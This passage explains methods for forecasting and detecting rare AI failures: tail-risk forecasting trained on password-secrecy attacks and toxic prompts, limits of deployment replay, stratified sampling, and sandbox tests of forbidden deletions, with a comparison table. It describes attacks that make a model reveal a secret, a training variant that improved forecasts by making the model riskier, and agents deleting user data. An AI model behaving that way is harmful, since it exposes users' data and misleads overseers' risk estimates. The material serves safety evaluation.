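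### When a rare kind of request is missing

Schwarzer and Niekum tested the forecasting method developed by Jones and colleagues on real user prompts marked as toxic. They forecast the highest chance that a reply would begin with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all 11 models they tested.

A forecast can be too low if the test lacks a rare kind of request. In one experiment, a model had to keep a password secret, and 0.32% of the prompts were unusually effective attacks. A test of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing none of these attacks, while a set of 891 has a 94% chance of containing at least one. When the test contains none, the forecast extends a line through the ordinary prompts and misses the much higher risk from the attacks.

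Schwarzer and Niekum tried to solve this by training the model so that its risks would be easier to forecast. They repeatedly divided the training prompts into a small test set and a larger set, used the small set to forecast the highest risks in the large one, and changed the model's weights to reduce the forecast error. This training can also reduce the error by making the model more dangerous. In a version without safeguards against this, the forecasts improved while the highest chance of revealing the password rose from about 11% to over 50%.

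The main method therefore blocks training signals that would raise a prompt's risk. In the password experiment, it reduced the average squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60. The gentler method reduced it by a factor of 3.2 on the real toxic prompts. These improvements are useful, but the training and test sets contained the same kinds of prompt, so the results don't show that the method would work on a kind of attack missing from training. The largest model tested had 8 billion parameters.

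### What replay cannot find

Replay can find only failures that occur often enough to appear in the conversations it uses. OpenAI says its Deployment Simulation experiments couldn't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues add that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a replay of one million.

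One suggested improvement is stratified sampling. The shop could search a million old conversations for ones involving shared accounts, find about 100, and replay each one 100 times. That would give 10,000 attempts and about ten expected disclosures, but from only 100 real situations. If most of the risk came from a rarer situation that wasn't among them, the estimate would be too low.

Williams and colleagues also warn that stratified sampling may not be enough when a failure comes from a new ability. If the shop starts letting its agent send replacement goods to a different address, thieves might soon learn to exploit this. The old conversations contain no such requests, so someone has to imagine the attack and test it. OpenAI therefore recommends combining replay with tests in which people deliberately try to make the model fail, and with separate analysis of rare, severe risks.

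For irreversible actions, the developer also needs protection that works when the model makes a mistake nobody predicted. Vaughan argues that Codex's sandbox and approval rules can keep a mistaken deletion from reaching the user's data. A developer can test this protection without waiting for a rare mistake by making a simulated agent attempt the forbidden action in every run. If the sandbox blocks all 10,000 attempts, its failure rate for such attempts is probably below 3 in 10,000. If the agent makes such an attempt in 1 in 10 million real tasks, damage would then occur in fewer than about 1 in 30 billion. This estimate holds only if users keep the sandbox on and the real attempts resemble the tested ones.

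| Type of failure | Logs | Simulation | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent, such as asking twice for an email address | Reveal it quickly, but after many users have experienced it | Reveals it cheaply if the tasks and users are realistic | Can estimate its rate before release, with some large errors |
| Rare but foreseen, such as disclosing an address from a shared account | Provide examples and show how common the dangerous situation is | Usually the best choice, because the developer can create thousands of cases | Can focus on relevant conversations if the log contains enough of them |
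| Rare and unforeseen, such as deleting a home folder while creating a temporary one | May provide the first evidence, after someone has been harmed and has noticed | Usually misses it unless a broad search happens to find it | May find it if old conversations trigger it often enough, but is likely to miss failures caused by new abilities |
| Irreversible, such as deleting data with no backup | Can help protect later users, but not the first one harmed | Can test both the agent and the protection around it without real loss | Can reveal an attempted action safely if the tools are simulated |
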